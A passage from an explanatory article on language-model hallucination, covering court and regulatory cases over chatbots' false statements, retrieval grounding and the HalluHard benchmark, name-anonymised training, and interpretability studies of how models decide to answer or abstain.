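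The chat took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision doesn't establish what technology the airline used. The chatbot may not have used a language model, so the case is poor evidence about hallucination. It matters for its rule on liability, which doesn't depend on how the software produced the answer and would apply equally to a chatbot that quoted last year's fares. However, a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence about what care it had taken.

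### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, to help business owners with local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

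The chatbot gave answers that contradicted the law, although the city had said it drew on more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages for businesses. The city's description suggests some form of retrieval, but the city did not publish enough detail to show whether the software fetched the wrong pages or the model misused or failed to use the right ones.

The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot running as a pilot, and the city strengthened its warnings that answers could be wrong and were not legal advice. Such a warning makes little sense on a service whose purpose is to explain the rules. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would shut down the chatbot to save money.

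The duties here fell mostly on the users. An employer who followed the chatbot's advice and took workers' tips would still have broken the law, and the workers would have lost the money. Whether the employer could recover anything from the city is less clear than in Moffatt's case, because suing a government for wrong advice is often harder than suing an airline.

### False statements about people under European data law

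A false answer can harm someone who has never used the model. In Europe, one option for such people is to complain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This requirement covers both invented claims, such as a crime the person never committed, and outdated ones, such as a job they left two years ago.

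The privacy organisation noyb has used it against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data-protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but not correct the date.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The murders were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to impose a fine.

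Progress has been slow. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to the Irish regulator, which supervises OpenAI's European business. In March 2025, the Irish regulator said it was still working on the complaint.

It is hard to say what OpenAI would have to correct in response to these complaints, because a model's weights have no entry for a birthday that the company could change. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious later that year, saying that whether a model contains personal data has to be judged case by case.

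If the duty covers only outputs, a filter that blocks questions about Holmen might satisfy it. noyb rejects this because the false information could remain inside the model. A filter also blocks true statements, although that may be acceptable for a private citizen. OpenAI's models can now search the web for people, which would have helped with Holmen's question but does not change the weights.

### Defamation suits in the United States

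American plaintiffs have relied on defamation law, with little success in court so far. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that described him as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several separate reasons. No reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the claim as fact, because the journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, had a copy of the real lawsuit and soon established that the claim was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage, since the journalist never published the claim.

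Much of this reasoning depends on who the reader is. The case would be stronger if a false accusation reached an employer or a customer who believed it and acted on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, made that kind of claim in 2025. It sued Google over false statements in AI-generated search summaries that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and said it had lost contracts as a result.

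Other disputes end in settlements, which may compensate the claimant but leave the legal question open. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court went further in 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. TCI's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* recounts that, for some searches combining the name of a Munich publisher or its subsidiary with words such as "scam", the summary described the companies as "known for dubious business practices". According to UTS (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam".

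On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction prohibiting Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Earlier German rulings had largely shielded search engines from liability for the pages they list. The Munich court held that this protection does not extend to AI Overviews and that Google is directly liable for them (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

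According to the trade site PPC Land, the court gave three reasons. First, Google's summaries were in its own words and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Second, treating the summaries as search results would leave victims with no remedy, because there would be no other publisher to sue. Third, the summaries did not qualify for the protection given to a person's opinions, because an algorithm had produced them.

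The second reason matters most for hallucination. AI Overviews are a form of retrieval grounding, and each one includes links. Here the model combined material from different pages into an accusation that none of them made, so the links did not help the publishers.

Google argued that users can follow the links and check. The judges rejected this, much as the Canadian tribunal had refused to make Moffatt compare two parts of a website. The Georgia judge gave warnings more weight, but in that case the journalist had checked. Walters also wanted a different remedy from the publishers. He sought damages, while they sought an injunction to stop the statements, and German law allows one without proof that the speaker was at fault.

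The Munich decision is not final. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management, and other courts may not follow it. If the reasoning stands, it could apply to any chatbot that writes about real people, since a closed-book answer is even more clearly the system's own wording than a summary of search results.

### What regulators and standards bodies expect of deployers

Most guidance for organisations that deploy language models is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation" among the risks in its 2024 profile for generative AI, and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition is broad enough to include outdated answers. NIST advises organisations to check the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and to keep checking them afterwards. It also warns against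 judging a system from a few anecdotal tests.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes misinformation in its 2025 list of the ten main risks of language-model applications. The entry covers invented facts, false claims of expertise and code that relies on non-existent packages, and gives the Air Canada case as an example. Because OWASP treats users' overreliance as part of the problem, its recommendations include clear labels and user training as well as retrieval and human review.

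FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, told its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A misleading message to a customer breaks the rules whether an employee or a chatbot wrote it, and the firm has to supervise both. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA names hallucination as a risk and suggests that firms test their systems for accuracy, have people review the output, and keep records of prompts, answers, and which model version they used and when.

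If a firm discovers that its assistant has been quoting last year's fees, it can use those records to find the customers who received them and give them the correct ones. Air Canada learned of its chatbot's mistake from a screenshot that Moffatt had kept.

Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal force indirectly. Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful organisation would have done, and a claimant can cite published guidance as evidence of that. In 2026, a deployer that had never tested its chatbot against its own policies would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an error.

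## Retrieval grounding: legal research tools and the HalluHard tests

Retrieval grounding is the standard remedy for missing and outdated knowledge, and it works very well on short factual questions. An answer based on retrieved pages can still be false, as Google's AI Overviews show. Even with retrieval, long answers about law, medicine and research contain many claims that the cited sources don't support.

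### From documents to a cited answer

Suppose a tenants' association wants an assistant that answers questions about German tenancy law. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the statutes and court decisions into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and indexes them. A keyword index scores each passage by how many of the question's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words, usually with a formula called BM25.

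A dense index compares meanings instead. A model turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers called embeddings. Each passage's score is the dot product q·d, where q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. Training adjusts the model to raise this score for questions and passages that belong together and lower it for pairs that don't.

The choice of index matters when people and documents use different words. A tenant may ask whether an email is enough to object to a landlord's notice, while the statute says "text form". A keyword search for "email" could miss the provision, but a dense search is more likely to find it.

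When a user asks a question, the software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. The model then computes p(answer | question, passages) instead of p(answer | question). The model also adds a citation to each claim, and the software can turn these citations into links.

The passages supply facts that were too rare for the model to learn. They also prevent outdated answers, as long as the association updates the index when parliament amends the law. The citations let a tenant or a lawyer check a claim that would otherwise have no visible source.

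### Where the pipeline fails

The search may not find the right document. When Prior and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on German law, web search helped only slightly but supplying the right statutes helped a lot, so most of the errors left after a web search came from not having the right text. Supplying the right text directly, as Wang and colleagues did with library versions, is only possible when someone already knows which document the question needs.

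The search may also find a document that is out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe a legal research tool that answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The *Casey* opinion is still in every legal database, and its text doesn't show that it was later overruled. To avoid this error, the software has to store each document's current status alongside its text and use that status in the search.

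Models sometimes give an answer even when the retrieved passages don't contain one. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, a small September 2026 test by a marketplace for AI agents, asked 16 models to extract details from web pages that lacked the requested detail but contained something similar, such as an old price but no current one. Without special instructions, the models filled in the missing detail 70.7% of the time. With a prompt to leave such fields empty and not guess, the rate fell to 20.2%.

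Every model improved. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 inventions in 36 attempts to one, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 to six. The pages were deliberate traps and each model had only one run, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens on ordinary pages. But it suggests that an operator who leaves out the instruction is taking an unnecessary risk.

Models can also guess when a long document doesn't contain the answer. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a metric that was missing from the document provided. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. Benchmarks that reward guessing may have encouraged this behavior.

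### When the weights and the document disagree

A model can have the right passage in its prompt and still give the old answer. The passage and the weights both influence the probability of each next token, and an ordinary model's design doesn't guarantee that the passage will have more influence. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment, for example, models usually repeated the year given in their prompt but kept writing as if it were a different year.

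Models also often make the opposite error of trusting a false passage over their own correct answer. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models, including GPT-4o, questions along with passages containing altered facts. The models replaced a correct answer with the passage's false one more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when the false value was implausible or when they had been confident in their own answer.

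Those models are now old, but the pattern explains why the conflict has no simple solution. A model trained to defer to documents will repeat whatever an outdated or malicious page contains. Training it to favor its own confident answers instead will make it reject good documents when its knowledge is outdated, since outdated knowledge seldom lowers its confidence. The model would need to identify which source is more reliable on the question at hand, and the passage alone often doesn't contain enough information to do that.

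Finally, a citation can lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". This is wrong, because SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. But a citation to the SimpleQA paper would have the right authors, title and year, so someone who only checks that the paper exists would miss the error.

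### Commercial legal tools in 2024

Lawyers seemed likely to benefit early from retrieval, because courts had begun to sanction them for citing invented cases and legal publishers already owned large databases of real ones. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters added AI assistants to their research services and marketed retrieval as protection against hallucination.

Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools in 2024: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without retrieval. They wrote or collected just over 200 questions and registered their analysis plan in advance. Some questions came from bar exams, some concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, and some rested on a false premise. People graded the answers.

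An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support its claims. By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on about 33% and GPT-4 on about 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations considerably, but the tools still hallucinated often. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI partly because it answered far fewer questions. It declined or gave an answer without proper support on more than 60% of the questions, and was fully accurate on only about a fifth.

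Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which it did not intend for general research into case law. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool but had not received it. When they later got access and added the tool, it did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests, on questions like those its customers ask, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis said its promise of hallucination-free citations meant that the links lead to real documents, not that every answer was correct.

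The objection that the test questions weren't typical is reasonable. Magesh and colleagues chose many of the questions because they expected them to be difficult, so 33% is a poor estimate of how often a lawyer would have met an error in daily use. But Thomson Reuters did not publish the questions or answers behind its own figure, and a lawyer can't tell in advance which questions will be hard. LexisNexis concedes the main point in its defence, since a link to a real case doesn't help if the case doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

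### HalluHard's conversations

The HalluHard benchmark, released in February 2026, reuses many of the same legal questions to test general-purpose models. Fan and colleagues built it from 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half of them well known and half with only 5 to 30 citations. The guidelines date from before 2023, so the benchmark tests whether a model supports its claims much more than whether its knowledge is current.

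A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The prompt requires a citation wherever an answer relies on a source and, for legal questions, the exact page.

For law, medicine and research, the researchers took 100 conversations per subject and picked up to five cited claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. The hallucination rate is the share of these claims that fail the check. For programming, it is the share of whole answers that contain an invented package, function or argument. The table shows results for the two models tested both with and without web search.

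| Model | Law, share of claims | Research, share of claims | Medicine, share of claims | Programming, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

In the best-known result, search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60% to 30%. These figures average all four columns, some of which count claims and others whole answers. On claims alone, the rate fell from about 71% to 31%. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's rate but made Opus's slightly worse, although the Opus difference of three points over 600 answers could be chance.

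Search helped least in law, where it made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 and reduced Opus's hallucination rate by about a quarter. The legal questions draw heavily on bar exams and established rules, which the models had probably learned well, so search had less to add. Without search, GPT-5.2 did better in law at its highest reasoning setting, with a rate of 25.7%, but its rate didn't fall steadily with more reasoning (it was 28.8% at the low setting and 33.5% at the medium one). More reasoning didn't help Opus.

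The 33% and 36% in law don't show that general assistants with search had only reached the level of Westlaw's 2024 tool, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers and HalluHard counts claims. If an answer makes five claims and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, 41% of answers will contain at least one failure. A third of claims failing is therefore much worse than a third of answers failing if the two tests are equally strict, though HalluHard is probably stricter.

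### How the judge decides

The automatic judge retrieves sources, a little like the systems it tests. One model extracts claims that come with a citation. Another writes search queries, receives five results at a time, and either stops when it has enough evidence or searches again, up to five times. The software downloads the promising pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant blocks, about 1,500 words at most. GPT-5 mini then judges whether the reference exists as cited and whether the source fully supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

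Earlier judges often checked claims against only the snippets on a search results page. In one case, a widely used judge called SAFE rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the snippets didn't mention it. HalluHard's judge opened a review article and found the supporting passage.

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table compares three automatic judges with the labels the postgraduates settled on.

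| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

In law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on support. These rates may be a little too high because the reviewer was checking existing decisions instead of starting from scratch.

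The judge makes mistakes in both directions. It rejected a reference to a physics article because the citation ended at page 644 and the article at page 645. It failed to confirm a real appeals court decision because its search didn't find the right record. But it accepted a claim about trademarks and puns that went well beyond what the cited opinion held. People disagree about such cases too, mostly over how closely a paraphrase has to follow the source.

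A judge that disagrees with people on about one claim in eight can't reliably distinguish two models whose scores are a few points apart. That error rate is unlikely to explain a drop from 84% to 30%, but the judge may exaggerate the drop because a model working from memory may cite a book that the judge can't open, while a model that searches cites pages that are online.

The judge fails a true statement if its citation has the wrong year or if the source supports only part of it. Opus 4.5's closed-book figure of 84% on research questions, for example, is the share of claims that its citations didn't support. The share that was false must be lower, perhaps much lower.

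### Search repairs references better than content

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references separately. A claim with a wrong reference automatically fails the content check, so their content figures include both kinds of error. Subtracting the rate of wrong references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a correct reference but go beyond what it contains.

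| Model, research questions | Wrong reference, share of claims | Correct reference, unsupported claim (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | ≈45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | ≈23% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | ≈47% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | ≈46% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both GPT-5.2 and Opus. It also halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source but weren't supported by it. For GPT-5.2, that share barely changed, at just under half.

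The researchers suggest that the models had trouble reading what they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links their searches returned. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Opus more often cited encyclopedias and similar pages, which are easier to read. If so, Opus's lower rate doesn't necessarily make it the better research assistant, because a scientist usually wants the original paper, and a better tool for opening PDFs might help GPT-5.2 more than improving the model itself would.

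An unsupported claim with a correct reference is harder to catch than an invented paper. A reader who clicks the link finds a real article on the right topic and has to read it to discover that it doesn't contain the claimed result.

Errors can also carry over within a conversation. In law, medicine and research, hallucination rates rose with each turn. The researchers attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes. They found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later, depending on the model. This is probably too small an effect to explain the whole increase, and later questions also tend to ask for more detail. In programming, hallucination rates fell because conversations moved from building something to fixing one function.

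The models in the study are all from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better, particularly if they can read PDFs. HalluHard's rates are therefore best taken as evidence about which errors remain when models use search.

### Why short questions make search look like a cure

Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. In Kalai and colleagues' closed-book experiments, GPT-5 got 49%. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest possible score, which suggests that search has almost solved the problem.

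But SimpleQA doesn't test most of the ways retrieval fails. Each question has one short, undisputed answer that a single page will often contain, sometimes in the search snippet itself. The answers don't change over time, so an old page is as good as a new one. The grader compares the answer with the expected one and ignores the citation, so a model could find the right date, link to a page that doesn't mention it, and get full marks.

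Error rates can stay low even in long answers when models can browse. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 family and some older models on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies. Without browsing, between 3.7% and 37.7% of claims were wrong, depending on the model. With browsing, every model OpenAI tested had an error rate of 5.7% or less, both on FActScore and on LongFact, a similar test about objects and concepts.

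The questions in these tests are about people and topics that many web pages describe. If one page is unclear, the model can use another, and it has probably already learned most of the facts in training. HalluHard includes questions about rarely cited papers and requires a specific source for each claim. So a developer whose users ask about well-known facts can expect search to remove most errors, while one building a tool for lawyers or scientists should expect results closer to those on HalluHard and should measure whether the citations support the claims.

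### Training a model not to remember

If stored facts interfere with a model's use of documents, one radical option is to keep the model from storing them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026) tries this by replacing names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, which show only the type of name. A name gets the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model can follow a story about PERSON184 without learning anything it could later connect to a real person. Dates and numbers stay, because removing them would make much of the text unintelligible.

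The researchers trained pairs of small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training text contained names. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each task. When someone asks the knowledgeless model a question, software replaces the names in the question and the documents with placeholders, the model answers using the placeholders, and the software restores the names.

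The knowledgeless models' answers were close to random without documents, as intended, but the models beat their ordinary counterparts when given documents. The table shows results for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models that received passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and FEVER contains statements to check for truth.

| Task | Score, ordinary | Score, knowledgeless | Declined, ordinary | Declined, knowledgeless |
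|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The paper summarises these as relative gains of 20–25%. That is right for the two question-answering tasks, but the gain on FEVER is about 6%.

The knowledgeless model's advantage was larger when the search had missed the right passage. It then scored 62.7 against the ordinary model's 54.3, compared with 89.4 against 86.1 when the passage was among the results. This fits the theory that a model with nothing to recall is less likely to fill a gap from memory. Other ways of damaging the training text, such as masking random words or shuffling names, brought only small gains, so the effect seems to come from removing the link between names and facts.

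Placeholders may also make the task easier. If a question asks who founded a company and the passage contains only two PERSON placeholders, the model has only two candidates. The researchers report that the trends held when they varied how strongly they anonymised the text and whether they did so at query time, so this easier task is less likely to explain the whole gain.

This approach has substantial drawbacks. The model can't answer even the simplest question about a named person or place without a search, and software that recognises names has to process every question and document. That software missed roughly one name in eight in the training text. It also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so the model may not link them to the same person, as an ordinary model learns to do in training.

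The method also targets only facts attached to the names of people, places or organisations, and much outdated advice contains no such names. For example, a model could learn "Objections to a notice need a handwritten signature" just as well from anonymised text as from the original. Removing names would help more with questions about who holds an office than with questions about superseded legal rules or safety limits.

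Nobody knows whether the gains would hold at the scale of a commercial model, which learns from trillions of tokens and has been trained extensively to use documents. Zhao and colleagues' external database is less drastic, since the model keeps the rest of its knowledge.

### What a model has to know in order to search

The argument against making models forget what they learned in training is that they need knowledge to search well. A tenant may write only that the landlord wants them out and their mother is ill. To find the right provision, the assistant has to recognise a possible hardship objection and search for it. It then has to choose between a court decision, a law firm's blog and a forum post, and notice if a page describes the law as it was before 2025. A model that had read about *Casey* and its overruling could have questioned the document that misled the legal research tool.

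Stored knowledge also helps a model catch errors in retrieved documents. In the *ClashEval* experiments, models were more likely to reject an altered value the more implausible it was. A model can recognise an implausible drug dose only if it has stored some information about the usual one.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* has some contrary evidence. Dense search engines built from the knowledgeless models found the right passages more often than those built from ordinary ones. When the researchers let the models decide whether to search Wikipedia, the knowledgeless ones answered more accurately and made fewer unsupported statements.

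But these questions usually name the person or thing they are about, so a model can often search using the question as written. The tests show that a model can match questions to passages without knowing the facts, but they don't require it to work out that an ill mother is legally relevant. The opposing argument is about a larger part of research than this matching. Kim and colleagues found that confabulations were hard to correct even with outside information, which also favours stored knowledge.

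A compromise would be to keep the model's training-time knowledge but train it to prefer a reliable document when the two conflict. The model would still have to detect when it needs a document. Searching for every question is slow and expensive, but a model that chooses when to search may skip a necessary search because it is overconfident.

Fan and colleagues tested this kind of self-knowledge with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but were more likely to guess about the real ones, perhaps because training had made the names slightly familiar, so an answer seemed possible. A search would help most with obscure but real facts, so a model that relies on familiarity to decide whether to search may fail to search when it should.

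## Abstention: internal signals of ignorance and training models to use them

To search only when necessary, or decline when it should, a model needs some signal that the answer isn't in its weights. Fan and colleagues' questions about invented and obscure items suggested that models use the familiarity of a name as this signal. Studies of models' internal activity support this and also show that models often have more information about their own ignorance than is reflected in their answers. Training can make models use more of that information, but this training works much less well on errors that a model learned as facts.

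### Familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. A feature is a unit that tends to become active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas or sport. They traced which features led to a particular answer, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

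When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features active in any conversation with a user had switched that group on, so declining seems to be the default. Another group, active for unfamiliar names, reinforced the "can't answer" features. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball" because features for known people and known answers suppressed both groups.

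Without the chat format, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Declining to answer therefore appears to come from post-training.

Turning up the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes made it output words such as "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

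A similar error can happen without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined without any suppression. The features evidently respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the fact requested.

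This is only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The finding is more convincing because another group had already found similar features in other companies' models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones.

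In the smallest Gemma model, strengthening an unknown-item feature made the model decline nearly every question about unknown items. It even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening a known-item feature led it to invent a birth date for a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

The unknown-item feature also made later layers attend less to the name, so less information about the person reached the answer. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in models that had only been pretrained, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat versions, so post-training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

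*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model, shows how far familiarity and knowledge can diverge. Simple measures of internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. But of 42 athletes whose names the models recognised, the smallest model answered fully correctly for none and the largest for 19. Among familiar names, the same measures detected wrong answers no better than the model's uncertainty about its first token did. A classifier trained for this task did much better, so some information about correctness was present.

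### The signal to decline comes late

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models answer when their internal activity contains evidence that they should not. The study tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ contains questions with no definite answer. In SQuAD 2.0, some passages lack the answer. MuSiQue requires the model to combine several facts, and some of its questions come without one of the necessary documents.

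The researchers measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_decline(x)

Here z is a token's logit, the score a model calculates before converting scores into probabilities. z_answer is the highest logit among tokens that would begin an answer to question x, and z_decline is the highest among tokens that would begin a reply such as "Don't know" or "Unanswerable". A positive margin means that the most likely answering token is more probable than the most likely declining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made its top answering token about 26 times as likely as its top declining token (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

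The margin's average AUROC was 0.811, so a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

A model can rank questions fairly well and still set the threshold between answering and declining in the wrong place. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards declining about 32% of the answerable questions, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

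Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. Typically only about 5% of the components kept their settings under this pressure, and the researchers call these the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Components classed as promoting an answer tended to be in earlier layers, and those classed as promoting abstention in later ones. On questions that the models correctly declined, the balance typically shifted towards declining only in the last fifth of the layers.

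The late push toward abstention was often too weak. In this experiment, amplifying the abstention components up to threefold lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with thousandfold amplification, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

The account of an early push and a late correction is probably too simple. Disabling the components that supposedly promote answers made the models answer *more* often and made them much worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. This happened because the gating method classifies a component by whether it adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and a component can do that while pushing towards abstention overall. The "answering" components therefore also carry much of the information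 about when to decline.

Nguyen and colleagues used half of the questions to train a separate classifier, a small neural network, on the contributions of the circuit's components. The classifier was right about whether to answer or decline for 81.4% of the test questions, compared with 69.2% when deciding by the sign of the margin. It also cut false abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%.

The same kind of classifier did no better than the margin when it used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, so the choice of components matters. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's full activations, got about 79% right. Semantic entropy, which checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning, had an average AUROC of only 0.53 here, apparently because a model can give the same unfounded answer every time.

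On two datasets not seen in training, the classifier still beat the margin for every model by an average of 6.9 points, a little over half the original gain.

These experiments test whether a model detects that a question is unanswerable, which is different from detecting that it never learned the answer. The question of Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, has an answer, whether or not a model has learned it. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, and in two of their three datasets the evidence that something is missing is in the supplied text. Using the circuit also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial assistants don't have.

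### Questions answered and errors made

Whatever the signal, someone has to choose a threshold, and that threshold determines coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Suppose a calibrated model receives 1,000 questions and is 95% confident on 400 of them, 75% on 200, 50% on 200 and 10% on 200.

| Minimum confidence to answer | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong, share of answers given | Declined but would have been right |
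|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 650 | 350 | 35% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 630 | 170 | 21% | 20 |
| 75% | 60% | 530 | 70 | 12% | 120 |
| 95% | 40% | 380 | 20 | 5% | 270 |

The first 200 refusals withhold 20 right answers and prevent 180 wrong ones. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% withholds 150 right answers and prevents only 50 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

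Changing the threshold can't make up for a poor signal. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, declining 400 of 1,000 questions would leave about 390 right answers and 210 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers would still be 35%, so the user would lose about 260 right answers and have no more reason to trust the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues' false-abstention rate of 12.7% overstates how many correct answers users lose, because it includes questions that the model would have got wrong. The last column excludes those questions.

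### Training with refusals and rewards

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it examples. In R-Tuning, a developer finds questions that the model can't answer, labels them "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on these labels along with ordinary answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared their own method with a version of this. They had the model try each training question 256 times and relabelled it only if every attempt failed.

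This test of knowledge is easy to pass by guessing. A model that picked birthdays uniformly at random would have about a 50% chance of getting a given date right at least once in 256 attempts. Training would then encourage it to answer about half of the questions it had been guessing on.

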